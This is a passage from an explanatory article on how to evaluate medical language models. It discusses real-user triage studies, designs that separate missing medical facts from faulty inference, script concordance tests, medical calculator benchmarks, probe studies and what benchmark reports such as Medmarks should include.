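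The control group did better at naming conditions than the people using models. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and about 43% of participants overall chose correctly. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that task, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice.

Exam scores didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues found 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, while people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20%.

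Simulated users weren't a good substitute for people either. When language models took the participants' place, they chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. In most scenarios, they chose the right action either every time or never, while real people varied much more. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real participants' success in the same scenarios. Johri's conversations, which also used a simulated patient, may therefore understate how much accuracy falls with real patients.

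The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or might panic. The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models could ask better questions and give clearer advice, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend that future triage tests let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers. This would show what a model advises once it has the blood sugar reading, but not whether a real patient would supply it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the person never mentioned any further symptoms.

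## Which test designs separate missing facts from faulty inference?

If a model's advice to a patient with ketoacidosis is to wait two days, the model may lack the fact that the condition is an emergency, or it may have that fact and still reach the wrong conclusion about the case. Changing the answer format can't show which error occurred. A tester can get closer by keeping the format fixed and varying the facts available to the model or the inferences the question requires.

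### Ask for the facts, then ask about the case

For the ALS vignette, the tester would start with a short question for each fact the case needs. The tester might ask which nerve cells are damaged when a limb wastes and its reflexes weaken, then which genes cause inherited ALS. The model answers each question in a separate conversation, so that one question doesn't give away the answer to another. The tester then gives the model the vignette with its usual answer options.

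Suppose a tester does this with 200 four-option cases, and the model gets 130 of them right.

| Facts the case needs | Cases | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known | 120 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| At least one missing | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| All cases | 200 | 130 | 70 | 65% |

The overall score of 65% doesn't show that the model had every fact it needed in 30 of the cases it got wrong. Teaching it more medicine probably wouldn't help with those. The score also doesn't show that the model lacked some of the facts in 40 of the cases it got right. It may have guessed, eliminated the other options, memorised the answer or reached it in a way that the tester hadn't thought of.

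Lucky guesses affect both figures. If the model guesses blindly whenever it can't solve a case, the chance correction for the first group gives (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67, so the model solved about 80 of the 120 cases and guessed another 10 correctly. Its inference therefore failed in about 40 cases, not 30. In the second group, it solved about 27 cases in some other way and guessed another 13 correctly.

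The fact questions can also mislead. If they have four options, a model will appear to know about a quarter of the facts it doesn't know, just by guessing, so free-text questions in several wordings are safer. A model may state a fact when asked for it but fail to recall it during a case. The ALS vignette never mentions ALS, so a model could know about SOD1 and still not retrieve it. The table would classify that error as faulty inference, although it is arguably a failure of recall.

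Cases with a missing fact probably involve rarer diseases and may be harder for other reasons, so the 25-point difference between the two groups of cases doesn't measure the effect of the missing facts.

### Put the facts in the prompt

A second design avoids that problem by testing the model on each case twice, once as usual and once with the necessary facts in the prompt.

| Facts the case needs | Cases | Right, case alone | Right, facts supplied |
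|---|---|---|---|
| All known | 120 | 90 | 93 |
| At least one missing | 80 | 40 | 58 |
| All cases | 200 | 130 | 151 |

Supplying the facts turns a net 21 failures into successes. The other 49 remain, so missing facts can't fully explain them. In the first row, the model already knew the facts, so the reminder must have produced the small gain in another way, perhaps by showing what was relevant.

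The main weakness of this design is that a prompt that includes "SOD1 mutations cause some inherited ALS" names the disease the model was supposed to infer. A fairer prompt would list the diseases linked to all five options, so that the model still has to work out which one fits the man. The tester should also try a prompt with irrelevant medical facts of the same length, because extra text alone can change a model's answers.

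Some existing material would suit these designs. The reasoning steps that physicians wrote for MedThink-Bench could supply the facts. Because the Glianorex is invented, a model would know nothing about it until the tester provided its textbook. PubMedQA already supplies most of the facts in the abstract that comes with each question.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

Another approach is to require an unusual inference using only facts that everyone should know. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) did this with mARC-QA, 100 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger the *Einstellung* effect, in which a familiar method stops people from seeing a better one.

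In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which normally suggests a brain bleed. But this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. Other questions put a test result near the usual cut-off for treatment, then add a detail that means the cut-off doesn't apply. About half the questions include an option to seek more information. To limit the role of missing knowledge, Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

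Five physicians averaged 66%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and OpenAI's o1 48%. When a question involved taking blood pressure from a patient with an amputated limb, o1 proposed measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Medmarks*, the suite of medical benchmarks, reports an average of 36.8% in 2026, but its 61 models include many small ones, so that average is a poor guide to how the best ones perform.

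On 20 of the 100 questions, most physicians answered incorrectly. Physicians averaged 36% on those 20, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%. On the other 80, physicians averaged 73%, while R1's score works out at about 52%. R1 therefore did about equally well on the questions physicians found hard and the ones they found easy, and trailed them only on the easy ones. Selecting the 20 questions by the physicians' errors exaggerates R1's lead on them, but the contrast still suggests that different things are difficult for physicians and the model.

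Kim and colleagues considered whether faulty questions could explain the doctors' errors. They argue that ambiguous questions would make R1's answers vary, whereas it was usually consistently right or consistently wrong over 15 runs. This argument is weak because the runs differed only by a few days in the patient's age. A model can give the same answer to an ambiguous question 15 times, and a wrong answer key would make a good model look consistently wrong.

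The test also lacks a control. To show that a familiar pattern caused an error, a tester would need an ordinary version of each question, such as one in which the same patient has a brain. If a model answered the ordinary version correctly and the altered one incorrectly, fixation would be a reasonable explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that expert review doesn't establish that the questions measure the *Einstellung* effect.

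Format also affects scores. In *Medmarks*, Grok 4's score on mARC-QA varied by 11 points when the researchers shuffled the options, but by only 2 when they repeated the test in the same order. Three medical models scored close to 0%, below chance, because their responses went off topic, so their scores are almost no evidence of how flexibly they reason.

### How much should a new finding change a diagnosis?

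A script concordance test gives the test-taker a case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then a new piece of information. The test-taker judges how the information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the treatment. In the ALS case, the new finding might be that the man has lost feeling in his right hand. Answers usually run from −2 (ALS is much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

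There is no single right answer, so the score depends on what a panel of experienced doctors chose. Suppose nine of 15 doctors choose −1, four choose −2 and two choose 0. Under the usual scoring rule, the most popular answer earns 1 point, and each other answer earns its number of votes divided by the most popular answer's votes. So −2 earns 4/9 (0.44) and 0 earns 2/9 (0.22).

Scores on these tests generally rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), 155 people took one. Medical students averaged 51.6, doctors training in the specialty 71.2 and specialists 76.7. The test is less good at detecting smaller differences in experience. *Assessment of Emergency Medicine Residents' Clinical Reasoning* found no significant difference between doctors in different years of training, but it included only 67 doctors across four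 years.

Script concordance tests do not consistently agree with other written tests. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* (Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues, 2017) compared them with short-answer cases in more than 500 students. In cardiology, the students scored 13.5 out of 20 on script concordance and 11.4 on short answers. In gynaecology, they scored 10.8 on script concordance and 11.4 on short answers. Each exam used only three script concordance tests and two short-answer cases, so the choice of topics could easily explain the reversal.

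In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues turned the method into a benchmark of 750 questions from ten international collections. GPT-4o scored highest of the four models in that version, with 63.6%. Models often scored below senior doctors in training, according to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, which attributes this to overconfidence. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports McCoy's view that models give too much weight to trivial details and fail to change their conclusions when the patient's information changes. Those are opposite errors, and a single score can't show which is more common in a model. A tester could report how often the model revised its conclusions too much and how often too little.

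Agreement with a panel is also an imperfect measure of correctness. A model that correctly judges ALS less likely but chooses −2 loses more than half the credit, while a model that always answers "no change" still earns some. Scores also depend on the panel's size. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark for emergency medicine, uses three physicians because a large panel would be too much work. Under the usual scoring rule, if the three gave different answers, each answer would earn full credit.

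The test doesn't isolate inference either. A model will misjudge the new finding if it doesn't know that ALS usually spares sensation. Asking for that fact separately, as in the 200-case example, would solve this problem.

### Formula, patient data and arithmetic

Medical calculations are easier to break into steps. Each question in MedCalc-Bench provides a patient's notes and asks for a value, such as a risk score or a due date. The benchmark has 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 medical calculators. *Medmarks* reports that the models it tested scored 43.9% on average without a calculator.

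Suppose the question asks for a 70-year-old woman's creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well her kidneys filter blood. She weighs 60 kg and her latest creatinine level is 1.4 mg/dL. A common formula gives

0.85 × (140 − 70) × 60 / (72 × 1.4) ≈ 35 mL/min

where the 0.85 applies to women. A model that forgets the 0.85 gets 42, which is a failure of recall. A model that picks up an older creatinine level of 1.0 from the notes gets 50, which is a failure to extract the right data. A model with the right formula and data can still get the sum wrong. The answer has to be within 5% of the correct value, so all three models score zero.

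A tester can separate these failures by supplying the formula, then the patient's values, then a calculator, and noting which addition corrects the answer. *Medmarks* includes only the calculator test. Some models improved greatly with a calculator or a program that runs code, but OpenAI's gpt-oss models and most of the Qwen reasoning models barely changed. Arithmetic probably wasn't the main problem for the models that barely changed, unless they didn't use the tools.

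*Medmarks* examined cases where a model answered correctly without tools but incorrectly with them. GPT-5.1 had 54 such cases, and in 44% of them it never used a tool. Gemini 3 Pro had 44, and in 13 of them it received the correct result from a tool and then gave a different answer. GLM-4.7 had 219, nearly half of which failed because the answer was in the wrong format. Offering a calculator to remove arithmetic from the task therefore also tests whether a model can use one.

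Some of the calculators add up points for risk factors instead of using a formula. Deciding whether a patient meets each criterion can take medical judgement, but the test grades only the total. If a model wrongly includes one factor and wrongly omits another worth the same number of points, it gets full marks. Doctors normally look up the formulas, so a model that fails only because it can't recall one may still be clinically useful once it has access to a reference.

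### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model could also contain the relevant information but not use it in its answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 patient messages and vignettes to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases to contain a hazard, and the model flagged 65 of these (45%) in its written answers. A linear probe, like those in the triage research, separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly using the model's internal numbers.

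Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but they get that figure by subtracting one kind of measurement from another. The probe's 98.2% is how often it would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one. The model's 45% is the share of hazards it flagged, which depends on how readily it flags any case. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly and the model's answers were correct in 70%, so the comparable gap, in accuracy, is about 26 points.

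Marking errors explain part of even that gap. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and recorded a missed hazard if it found none. Its list of phrases left out "contact doctor", which the prompt had suggested as a possible action. With a better list, the detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. If the new list produced no extra false alarms, the model's accuracy would be about 80%.

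The probe also had an easier task than it seems. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages about patients. A program that identified only the source of each case and called every physician-written one hazardous would be right 80% of the time. The probe scored 96.4% on the ranking measure even at the model's first layer, where little processing has taken place, so it may have relied largely on the words in the text. It had also learned from the physicians' labels that privacy concerns and missed prescriptions count as hazards, whereas the model had to infer this from a short prompt.

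Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's internal numbers. Their best method added the average difference in those numbers between the cases the model had caught and those it had missed. At the highest strength, it fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 correct detections. Another method identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 changed no verdicts. So the information a probe can read may play little part in producing the answer.

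*MedProb* (2026) reports similar gaps for models that answer questions about medical images. On a set of pathology images, probes trained on the internal numbers of Med-Flamingo 9B reached 85.4% accuracy, while the model's own answers reached 41.8%. Both figures are accuracies, so comparing them is fairer here. The gap was only about 10 points for a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, on a different set. But probes learn from labelled examples and can pick up which answers are common in a benchmark, so part of their advantage may not reflect knowledge stored in the model.

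A tester can check whether a model lost information without examining its internals. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), which found that clinical models lose accuracy when patients tell their own stories, includes a two-stage test. The model first rewrites the patient's story in another form. In a new conversation, it then sees only its rewrite, the question and the options. If the rewrite leaves out a symptom the patient mentioned, such as a stiff leg, the model lost that information while reading. If the rewrite includes the symptom and the answer is still wrong, the failure happened after reading.

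### Scoring the whole case

Patients need a series of correct decisions, so some researchers score the whole case. If a model is right 90% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it has an 81% chance of getting two steps right and a 59% chance of getting five right. The same arithmetic applies to the Polish questions with five statements.

In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) applied this kind of scoring to 189 cases from China's medical licensing examination. Each case had two to four questions, and they gave a model credit for the case only if it got every question right. They also calculated how many cases each model should pass if its errors were independent.

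| Model | Questions right | Whole cases right | Whole cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Cha and colleagues conclude that models do substantially worse when they have to answer several interdependent questions. But the last two columns nearly match, so the drop is about what we would expect if errors on each question were independent. Independent errors would also explain their finding that larger models have a smaller gap between question and case scores. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got 74.4% of questions and 48.1% of cases right, and independent errors would give about 48% of cases.

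The study by Cha and colleagues could not detect a failure to connect the steps, because the models answered each question in a separate conversation. A wrong diagnosis in the first question could not affect the treatment chosen in the second. Cha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

If errors did carry over, they would tend to fall in the same cases. A model that misdiagnosed a few patients and then got everything else about them wrong would pass more whole cases than the table's last column predicts, so a high case score isn't always a sign of better reasoning. A more useful test would keep each case in one conversation and run it twice, once with the model's own diagnosis and once with the correct diagnosis supplied before the treatment question. The difference between the runs would show how much a wrong diagnosis lowers treatment accuracy, and the errors that remained with the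 correct diagnosis would come from the treatment step itself.

### What an evaluator should report

*Medmarks* is a useful test of current practice because it covers 30 benchmarks and 61 models and anyone can rerun it.

Evaluations should report the effects of content and format separately. *Medmarks* divides its benchmarks into those that a program can mark and those that need a judge model. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among all the models on the first group and eighth of twelve on the second. The two groups contain different questions, so this drop could come from the format, the content or the judges.

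The main score also mixes kinds of content. It is a "win rate", the share of other models that a model beats, averaged across benchmarks with more weight for larger ones. MedMCQA, which is mostly recall, therefore counts nearly twice as much as mARC-QA. A developer who wants to know whether a model's problem is missing facts or faulty reasoning has to look at the individual benchmarks.

To isolate the effect of format, an evaluator should report paired results for the same items. For example, two models could each score 80% on 100 questions with answer options and 60% without them.

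| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 60 | 45 |
| Right only with options | 20 | 35 |
| Right only without options | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong both ways | 20 | 5 |

Model A simply loses 20 answers when the options are removed. Model B's answers change on half the questions, which suggests unstable answers or unreliable marking. *Medmarks* has some paired tests. It shuffles the options and compares MedBullets with four and five options, which affected small models most. But these tests are all still multiple choice, so they can't show what happens when the options are removed.

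Chance-corrected scores matter when comparing benchmarks. The average *Medmarks* score is 78.4% on the four-option MedQA and about 24% on the ten-option MedXpertQA. After correction, these become 0.71 and 0.15. The correction doesn't affect the win rates because it doesn't change the order of the models within a benchmark.

An evaluator who uses a judge model should include **a human audit of its verdicts**. *Medmarks* used blind human comparisons of candidate judges, concentrating on answers where the judges disagreed. It dropped Gemini 3 Flash from numerical marking because the model marked too generously. This is a good way to choose a judge, but it doesn't give an error rate. To measure that, clinicians need to mark a large random sample of accepted and rejected answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

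The questions also need to be checked. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* found MedQA items that depended on a missing photograph or heart tracing, and a MedMCQA item that read only "Concentration of tropicamide", followed by four numbers without units. *Medmarks* doesn't estimate how common such items are, so a reader can't tell how much they lower the scores.

Finally, at least some of the questions should be **previously unpublished**. *Medmarks* has none, because it uses only public benchmarks so that others can check its results. The secure question bank used to test 34 models on Chinese medical questions can't be inspected by outsiders. An evaluator could have both unpublished questions and checkable results by writing new cases, testing every model on them, and then publishing the cases with the models' answers. Others could then check the marking, but the next round of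 models would need new cases.
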